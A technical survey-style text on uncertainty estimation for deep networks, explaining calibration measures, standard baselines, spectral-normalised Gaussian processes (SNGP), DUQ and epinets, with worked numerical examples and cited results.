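# Spectral-normalised Gaussian processes and epinets as uncertainty estimators for deep networks

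## Epistemic uncertainty, calibration and the standard baselines

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is the study of how to give each of a neural network's predictions a number that shows how far it can be trusted. A doctor reading a network's suggested diagnosis, for example, needs to know how reliable it is. Ordinary networks already produce such a number, but it is often too high, and it can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The most dependable remedy has been to train several networks and compare their predictions, which multiplies the computation required. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and the epinet try to get similar information from a single network.

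### From features to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, say a photograph, to one of K classes. Most of its layers form the backbone, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, one raw score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

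$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the network's confidence in its prediction.

This calculation doesn't measure how closely the input resembles the training data. The softmax compares the classes with one another, and the probabilities add up to one whatever the input is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

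Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem occurs in a very common family of networks. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so each network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. An input moved outwards from the origin along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes linearly with distance. In almost every direction, given a mild condition on the weights, the differences between the logits grow without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

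### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects, because the outcome itself varies. For example, suppose someone new to a town is waiting for a bus without a timetable. Part of her uncertainty about when it will arrive is epistemic, because it comes from inexperience and a few weeks at the stop will remove it. The rest is aleatoric, because it comes from traffic, and even a driver with twenty years on the route cannot predict the exact minute.

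The same distinction applies to classifiers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a training set with a hundred dogs and a single cat. A network trained on this set does badly on cats, and more cat photographs would help, so the uncertainty is epistemic. More photographs would not remove sensor noise or settle disagreements between labellers. The distinction is useful in practice because epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to collect more data.

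Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. The newcomer could watch the stop every weekday for a year and learn nothing about the Sunday service, while one Sunday would settle the matter. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed a prediction problem like this and proved that no amount of data from the training source reduces the uncertainty in it, although a single observation from elsewhere removes all of it. Such uncertainty still counts as epistemic here, since some data would remove it. How to measure epistemic uncertainty is less settled than how to define it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that researchers have used the term for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree.

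### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. If a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct; the illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that drew wide attention to the problem. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size $n_g$:

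$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions in three groups:

| Group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.095. The network is slightly underconfident in the low group and overconfident in the other two. These errors do not cancel because the formula uses absolute values. They would partly cancel if one subtracted the overall accuracy (0.71) from the overall mean confidence (0.785). ECE also depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field.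 Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width.

Two other scores look at each prediction separately and need no groups. Log loss (also NLL, for negative log-likelihood) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A probability of 0.9 on the truth costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so log loss punishes confident errors heavily. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

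$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (o_k - p_k)^2$$

It is at most 2. Lower is better for both. They are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise the expected score.

ECE lacks this property. Suppose 70% of messages are legitimate and 30% are spam, and a filter ignores the text and assigns every message a 0.7 probability of being legitimate. It is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE is zero. A second filter that always picks the correct label with a confidence of 0.95 has a worse ECE, 0.05. The proper scores correctly favour the second filter, with a log loss of 0.05 against 0.61 for the first and a Brier score of 0.005 against 0.42. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, make the same objection to using ECE as a training objective.

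Real methods can have this problem too. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) writes the expected Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the predictions separate the classes) plus a term that depends only on the class frequencies. The filter that ignores its input has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. Resin then re-examined a published recalibration method that sorts each class's probabilities into bins and replaces them with the frequencies observed there. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut average miscalibration across seven networks by about nine tenths, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence without the log loss or Brier score.

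### Unfamiliar inputs as a test

Calibration on ordinary test data does not show how a network behaves on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The standard test mixes ordinary test images with images from another collection. For instance, a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also receives photographs of house numbers. Each image gets an uncertainty score, which may be as simple as one minus the network's confidence.

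The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be badly calibrated and still have an excellent AUROC, or the reverse.

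The result also depends a good deal on the choice of OOD images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A score based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. Their broader objection is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An ambiguous image can deserve a high label uncertainty even if it is familiar. AUROC is still a useful test of whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, but a high value on one pair of datasets does not show that a method detects OOD inputs in general.

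### The baselines

The plain softmax needs only one training run and one pass per prediction. Its probabilities can reflect aleatoric uncertainty on familiar data, but a probability of 0.5 may come from either an ambiguous image or too little training, and the output doesn't show which. It also tends to be overconfident, because once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence is enough to lower the training loss further. Guo and colleagues found ECE values typically between 4% and 10%. Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any treatment. As an OOD score, plain softmax confidence remains surprisingly hard to beat.

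Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this guarantee. Fitting T takes a fraction of a second and can greatly improve calibration. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Any method that claims better calibration has to be compared with temperature scaling. But T is the same for every input, so it adds no information about which inputs are unfamiliar, and Hein and colleagues note that rescaling does not expose the confident predictions their theorem describes. Temperature scaling also does not separate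 epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep dropout on at prediction time, run the same input through the network several times and average the results. Training takes no extra computation, but ten passes take roughly ten times as much as one. Variation between passes represents epistemic uncertainty, and the average uncertainty within each pass represents aleatoric uncertainty. In practice, the networks that dropout produces closely resemble one another. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and that its estimates depend on the dropout rate.

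A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2017. The average of the members' probabilities is the prediction, and their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5, but only the disagreement suggests that more data might help. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Here that is 0.69 minus 0.33, or 0.37 when calculated from unrounded values. It would be zero if both members had given 0.5.

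An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and prediction work of a single network. Ensembles have been the reference standard in calibration and OOD detection, although Gillis and Trappenberg say their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. A more basic concern is that disagreement between members may be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members share, and Young proved that under some training regimes it can shrink to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains, and that under others it mainly reflects the scale of the random starting weights.

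The last-layer Laplace approximation takes a trained network and treats only the output layer's weights as uncertain. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss. The distribution is wide where the loss is flat, because many weight values fit the data about equally well, and narrows as the curvature increases. The method requires a curvature calculation after training but no retraining, and each prediction takes a single pass through the backbone. The spread of the weights represents epistemic uncertainty about the output layer, while the softmax still represents aleatoric uncertainty. The method does not capture uncertainty about the features, so if the backbone maps an unusual input onto familiar features, the output layer cannot distinguish it from a familiar input. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method's OOD detection as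 near or below that of plain softmax confidence.

Liu and colleagues at Google introduced SNGP in 2020 and published an extended version in 2022. SNGP applies spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the weight matrices, to the hidden layers so that the features better preserve distances between inputs. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose variance can grow as inputs get farther from the training data.

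Osband, Wen and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). An epinet is a small network that takes a backbone's features and a random vector, called the epistemic index, and adds a correction to the logits. The variation in output as the index changes represents epistemic uncertainty. The researchers evaluated the epinet mainly on joint predictions, which are the probabilities for the labels of several inputs together.

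## Spectral normalisation and the distances between inputs

The constraint on SNGP's hidden layers is based on an argument about what a classifier should predict when it has no relevant data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, the paper that introduced SNGP, and Liu and colleagues developed it further in the 2022 version.

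### The minimax argument

The possible inputs to a model consist of a training domain, from which the training data comes, and everything else. For a weather chatbot, everything else includes every sentence about something other than the weather. More training data brings the model's predictions closer to the true label probabilities inside the domain, but it doesn't help outside, because the labels there could follow any pattern. Since we can't minimise the expected loss on those outside inputs, we consider the worst case instead. We treat prediction as a game against an opponent, conventionally called nature, who sees the model's probabilities and picks the label that gives the model the highest loss.

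Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case, the true class is one of the two unlikely ones, and the log loss is 2.30. A uniform prediction has a log loss of 1.10 whichever class is true. Any other prediction has a higher worst-case loss, because it gives some class a probability below one third, and that class may be the true one. The uniform prediction also has the lowest worst-case Brier score (0.67, against 1.46 for the model's prediction), and Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of strictly proper scoring rules.

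The best prediction over all inputs is then a blend:

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution over classes that the model learned from its data, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain. If $\pi(x)$ is 0.5, a learned probability of 0.8 becomes 0.57 in the three-class example.

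A good prediction therefore requires an estimate of $\pi(x)$, and the proposal is to base it on the input's distance from the training data. A model is distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with this distance. An ordinary output layer is not distance aware, because its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between the classes. It can give high confidence to an input far from all the training data if the features are well to one side of the boundary.

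Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty, but their proof shows only that the optimal prediction depends on the probability $\pi(x)$. Distance is a natural way to estimate this probability, but an estimate of the training data's density might work as well. The formal definition of distance awareness also uses the average distance to the training data, which can give odd results. If the training points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the empty centre is at an average distance of 1 from them, while a point on the circle is at an average distance of 1.27. The centre therefore counts as closer to the training data than the training points do. SNGP's Gaussian process doesn't share this problem, because it responds mainly to nearby training points.

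Two assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that the true label outside the domain is as far as possible from the prediction. This is a sensible precaution for a cancer model, because a different tumour type may need a completely different treatment. It is too pessimistic when a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, receives an image of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. "Truck" is a reasonable guess there, but a uniform prediction gives it no more probability than any other class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this case and leave it outside their analysis.

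The other assumption is that there is a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with inputs that have two features, both usually close to zero, and a label that depends only on the first. A new input has the values 1 and 1000. The model should flag the second value if the features are medical measurements, but ignore it if the second feature is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data is the same in both cases, so choosing the distance requires knowledge of the problem.

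### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

Even if the distance between inputs is suitable, the backbone may lose it through feature collapse, and no output layer can then recover it. Ordinary training encourages this collapse because keeping information that doesn't help to separate the classes doesn't reduce the classification loss. In the two-feature example, a backbone can discard the second feature without losing any accuracy, but it then maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same point. Liu and colleagues describe a milder form, in which training stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes until differences in other directions contribute little to the distance.

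To rule out collapse, they ask the backbone h to satisfy a two-sided condition for every pair of inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

Here d is the distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. Such a function is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small, irrelevant changes such as pixel noise from moving the features very far. An upper bound alone would not prevent collapse, because a function that sends every input to the same point satisfies it.

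### The theorem for residual blocks

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it: $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. This structure makes the two-sided condition easier to guarantee. Suppose that $g_l$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. When two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most αd. The corrections can therefore bring the two outputs no closer than (1−α)d and push them no further apart than (1+α)d. In a network with L−1 such blocks, these factors multiply:

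$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1}, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$$

For 12 blocks the constants are as follows:

| α | Lower constant | Upper constant | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.14 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | about 530,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3,000 | about 10¹⁹ |

The guarantee is useful with α at 0.1, where two pairs of inputs that start equally far apart can end up with feature distances that differ by at most a factor of 11. With α at 0.5, the factor is about half a million, and the lower constant of 0.00024 allows distances to nearly collapse. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for values of α up to and including 1, but at 1 the lower constant is zero, so the theorem no longer rules out collapse. These are worst cases, which occur only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A real network may preserve distances much better,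 but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A small α also has a drawback. As α approaches zero, each block does little more than copy its input, and the network loses the ability to learn complicated functions.

### Power iteration and the bound c

The remaining task is to control α during training. In the simplest block, $g_l$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies an activation function that never increases distances, such as ReLU. $g_l$ therefore stretches distances by at most the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. If a block applies two weight matrices in sequence, the bound is the product of their spectral norms.

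Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it with power iteration. The algorithm starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Each round turns the vector further toward the direction that W stretches most. The estimate $\hat\lambda$ of the norm is the length of W times the current vector.

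For example, suppose W stretches the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, so its true norm is 2. A starting vector with equal coordinates gives a first estimate of 1.46, and one round of power iteration raises it to 1.996. SNGP runs only one round per training step. This is usually enough, because the weights change slowly and implementations normally keep the vector from one step to the next.

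The method then compares the estimate with a chosen bound c:

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} c\,W/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With c = 6, normalisation shrinks a matrix with an estimated norm of 9 by a third and leaves one with an estimated norm of 4 unchanged, so training can still produce any norm below c. The true norm can exceed c, because power iteration approaches it from below. In the example above, with c = 0.95, rescaling by the first estimate would leave a true norm of 1.30, and rescaling by the second would leave 0.952.

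### How much of the guarantee survives in practice

The theorem needs α below 1. Liu and colleagues recommend trying values of c such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2 and choosing the smallest that preserves the original network's accuracy. They chose 6.0 for their image networks and 10.0 for a network that classifies bacterial DNA. At these values the theorem gives no lower bound, and the upper constant for 12 blocks with α = 6 is about 14 billion. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that most work on single-pass uncertainty has also found that bounds above 1 perform better.

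The nominal value of c is also an unreliable guide to the actual stretch. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each channel of the features, can amplify what spectral normalisation has just reduced. For convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image, a common shortcut is to flatten the kernel into a matrix and take that matrix's norm. This can underestimate the stretch. A 3 × 3 kernel with every weight equal to 1/3 has a norm of 1 by this method, but it turns a uniform image of brightness 1 into one of brightness 3. Running power iteration through the convolution itself avoids this error. Liu and colleagues still say that their technique doesn't precisely control the true norm of convolutional layers, and suggest this as a likely reason those layers need a larger c.

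A more basic obstacle is that image networks reduce the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns them into 512 features. Smith and colleagues proved that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. Any image must have at least 2,560 independent directions in which a small step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many small steps in such directions can lead far from the original image while the features hardly change. Liu and colleagues accept this in their 2022 paper and aim to preserve distances only approximately.

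The theorem covers the whole space of possible images, most of which look like noise. Natural photographs probably occupy a much smaller, lower-dimensional region, and a network could still preserve distances there. But out-of-distribution inputs may lie outside that region.

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that could explain why the method works anyway. They noted that a layer that shrinks an image is equivalent to an ordinary layer followed by discarding some of the pixels, which destroys fine detail but keeps coarse (low-frequency) patterns. They then proved that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances if $g_l$ shrinks distances overall and the difference between the two images is mostly coarse. For the result to hold across a whole network, the differences between the intermediate features must also be mostly coarse.

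They tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, with bounds from 0.9 to 9 and with no normalisation. The condition on coarse content held for 86% of the images but, with bounds below 1, for only about 18% to 51% of the intermediate features. The theorem's conclusion held much more often. With bounds below 1, the correction in every block shrank low-frequency distances for all the pairs tested. With a bound of 6, it did so for 95% of cases in the first block, 92% in the second and all cases in the next two.

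The networks without normalisation had almost the same results, with 100% in the first block, 86% in the second and 100% after that, so a bound of 6 made little difference on this small network. Smith and colleagues observed that networks with loose bounds violated the property early in training but mostly satisfied it later, and they could not explain why. Residual connections and ordinary training may account for much of the benefit that the theory attributes to spectral normalisation.

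The researchers also produced feature collapse deliberately. Starting from a real image, they took random steps and removed from each step the part that would have changed the distance between the new features and the original ones. This produced pairs of images that were far apart in pixel values but had nearly identical features. Filtering out fine detail after every block prevented collapse between images that differed only in coarse content, but it greatly reduced accuracy. Pairs with collapsed features seem to be rare among natural images, but a distance-aware output layer would not protect against someone who constructed them on purpose.

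### Pixel distance and meaning

Spectral normalisation limits how much a network's representation changes relative to the raw input, but raw distance is often a poor guide to meaning. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many of its values without changing its content, while adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning. In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues argued that the two-sided condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances. In the 2022 version, they claimed more cautiously that if a network preserves raw distances, it also preserves meaningful ones, with looser constants.

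The guarantee loosens as the mismatch between the two distances grows. If two sentences are 100 times further apart in meaning than in wording, the guaranteed lower constant, measured against meaning, is 100 times smaller. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a small change in the input matters most. Spectral normalisation treats all directions alike, but data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, can teach the network which changes matter.

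For language tasks, Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. They normalised only the pooler, a single dense layer after the transformer layers, with c = 0.95. They left the transformer layers alone because they thought pretraining had already taught BERT to preserve distances and that further constraints might harm accuracy and calibration. Capping the weight matrices would not bound an attention layer anyway. Attention combines its inputs using weights that depend on those inputs, so its sensitivity can grow with the size of the inputs even if every matrix stays fixed. The residual-block theorem therefore does little to explain SNGP's results on text.

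### DUQ's gradient penalty

A few months before SNGP, van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent feature collapse by changing the training loss. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a centre in feature space. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and the distance to that centre is the uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro lists DUQ among the methods for epistemic uncertainty, but van Amersfoort and colleagues say it captures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and has no formal way to separate them.

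DUQ converts each distance into a similarity $K_c$ between 0 and 1, then adds a penalty based on how fast the sum of the similarities changes with the input:

$$\lambda \left( \Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Bigr\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the squared gradient equals 1, so it discourages both too much sensitivity and too little. If the output doesn't change with the input, the gradient is zero and the penalty is λ, whereas a one-sided version that penalises only gradients above 1 would be zero.

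The penalty is a weaker guarantee than a true lower bound. It constrains only a single sum, so the network can still ignore changes in any direction that leaves the sum unaffected. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why it works speculative, but the results are still encouraging. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the OOD data, a λ of 0.5 raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.906 for a plain softmax network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. It also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. On FashionMNIST, with handwritten digits as the OOD data, the best setting raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and a λ of 0.5 lowered it to 0.932.

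The penalty also slows training, which has to differentiate a gradient. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without it, while five ordinary networks took 105 seconds in total. Compared with the five networks, DUQ saves computation at prediction time but almost none in training.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports a further weakness of DUQ, which could not be trained to a reasonable quality with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The paper gives the gradient penalty as the suspected cause, and Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty can make deep residual networks unstable. With spectral normalisation in place of the penalty, the whole model trained after careful tuning, although two competing methods were more stable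 and gave better final results. Spectral normalisation acts directly on the weights and needs no second derivative, so it is much easier to add to an existing network.

### The two-moons experiment

Both research groups illustrated their methods on two moons, an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. Because the inputs are two-dimensional, one can colour every point in the plane by the model's uncertainty. An ideal model is confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else.

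Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points arranged in crescents. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ was confident even very far from the data. The one-sided penalty did not help, and regions of false confidence still extended beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, the confident region matched the data closely. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal line.

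Liu and colleagues used 500 points per class and a much deeper network, with 12 residual layers of 128 units. They also placed a third cluster of points in the plane, unseen in training, to represent OOD inputs. For comparison, they fitted an exact Gaussian process directly to the coordinates, which is feasible for such small problems and often the gold standard for them. An ensemble of ten networks and MC dropout were each uncertain near the class boundary but confident about the unseen cluster.

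With a Gaussian-process output layer but no spectral normalisation, the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on the distance from the class boundary, probably because the hidden layers had discarded information that the classification didn't need. Adding spectral normalisation made the map of uncertainty look much like that of the exact Gaussian process. The Gaussian-process layer was also necessary. In a related demonstration with a six-layer network, spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer improved the features but left the network confident far from the data.

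Two moons is an unusually favourable case, however. Straight-line distance in the plane is the meaningful distance by construction, and the network expands the input from 2 to 128 dimensions without having to discard anything. With photographs, straight-line distance between pixel values is not the meaningful distance, and the network does have to discard information. On CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalisation to a network with a Gaussian-process layer left the ECE unchanged at 0.017.

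## The Gaussian-process output layer

At best, spectral normalisation produces features whose distances reflect the distances between inputs. SNGP uses these distances by replacing the ordinary output layer with a Gaussian process (GP), whose uncertainty depends on how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

### Distance and variance in a Gaussian process

Before it has any data, a GP treats the logit of every input as a random number with mean zero, and a kernel specifies how strongly the logits of two inputs vary together. SNGP applies the radial basis function (RBF) kernel to the features h and h′ of two inputs:

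$$k(h, h') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The amplitude σ² is the variance of a logit before training. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the kernel value falls as the distance between two inputs' features grows. With both set to 1, the kernel value is 1 for inputs with identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

Training data reduces the variance. For a new input x, the remaining variance is

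$$v(x) = \sigma^2 - k_*^\top V k_*$$

where $k_*$ lists the kernel values between x and each training example, and V is a matrix that depends only on the training data. The subtracted term represents how much the training examples reveal about the new logit. Far from all of them, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the variance returns to σ².

For example, suppose the only training example has an observed value of 4, measured with a noise variance of 0.1:

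| Distance from the example | Kernel value | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

As an input moves away from the training data, a logit's mean falls to zero and its variance rises. If the means fall to zero for all classes, the softmax prediction is uniform, which is minimax-optimal for an input outside the training domain. The variance levels off after about three length scales, so it is about the same for distant and extremely distant inputs.

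Exact Gaussian-process inference requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, so the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. The matrix also changes at every training step because the features change. In classification, the exact distribution of the logits given the class labels has no closed form. SNGP uses random features to avoid the large matrix and a Laplace approximation in place of the exact distribution.

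### Random cosine features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2007 that a list of random cosines can approximate a kernel. SNGP computes D of them from the backbone's features:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos\bigl(W h(x) + b\bigr)$$

The entries of W are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and those of b are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. A length scale ℓ other than 1 requires dividing h(x) by ℓ first.

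To see why this works, take σ² = 1, a single row w of W and a single offset b. The product of the cosines for two inputs is

$$2\cos(w^\top h + b)\cos(w^\top h' + b) = \cos\bigl(w^\top(h - h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w^\top(h + h') + 2b\bigr)$$

The last term averages to zero over all offsets b, and the first term on the right averages to exactly the RBF kernel over all w. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) is the mean of D such products, so it approximates the kernel. With 1,024 features and σ² = 1, the typical error is between 0.02 and 0.03, and four times as many features would halve it.

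Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features for images and DNA and 2,048 for BERT, and they recommend a length scale of 2. They found that neither the number of features nor the length scale mattered much, probably because the backbone adapts to the kernel during training.

The logit for class k is then a weighted sum, $g_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta_k$, with learned output weights $\beta_k$. This reduces the GP to a linear model with 1,024 weights per class, which gradient descent can train together with the backbone. Because cosines stay between −1 and 1, the logit's magnitude never exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\|\beta_k\|$, however far the input is from the data. The logits of an ordinary ReLU network have no such limit, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues about extreme confidence far from the data relies on this.

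### The Laplace posterior

The trained weights give one logit per class but no variance. To get a variance, SNGP places a Gaussian distribution around the trained output weights, as the last-layer Laplace baseline does, but its weights act on cosine features rather than the backbone's raw features. With raw features, the variance is zero for an input whose features are all zero, even if no training example was near it. The cosine features have roughly the same length for every input, so the variance is low only for inputs similar to the training data.

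The calculation starts from a prior distribution in which each output weight has mean zero and precision τ, where precision is the inverse of variance. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus τ/2 times the sum of the squared output weights. For two classes, the precision matrix of the trained weights is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the first class for training example i, and $\phi_i$ is its list of cosine features. Each example adds precision in the direction of its own features. The amount depends on $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 for an uncertain prediction of 0.5 but only 0.001 for a prediction of 0.999. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore adds very little precision, and the variance can remain large even for familiar inputs.

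SNGP accumulates the sum batch by batch during the last epoch, since only one pass through the training data is needed. Strictly, the backbone should be frozen during that epoch, because otherwise the features of early batches would differ from those of later ones. Liu and colleagues found that freezing it made no significant difference, most likely because the features had already settled.

Inverting the matrix after the last batch gives the covariance Σ. The matrix has 1,024 rows regardless of the number of training examples, so the inversion takes about a billion operations, around 100,000 times fewer than the inversion in an exact Gaussian process for CIFAR-10. Accumulating the matrix takes time proportional to the number of examples.

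For a new input, the variance of the logit is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$$

Suppose there are only two features, τ is 1, and the training data adds 9 to the precision in the first direction and nothing in the second. The precisions are then 10 and 1, so the variances are 0.1 and 1. A new input with features (1, 0) resembles the training data and gets a variance of 0.1, while one with features (0, 1) is unlike any of the training data and gets a variance of 1.

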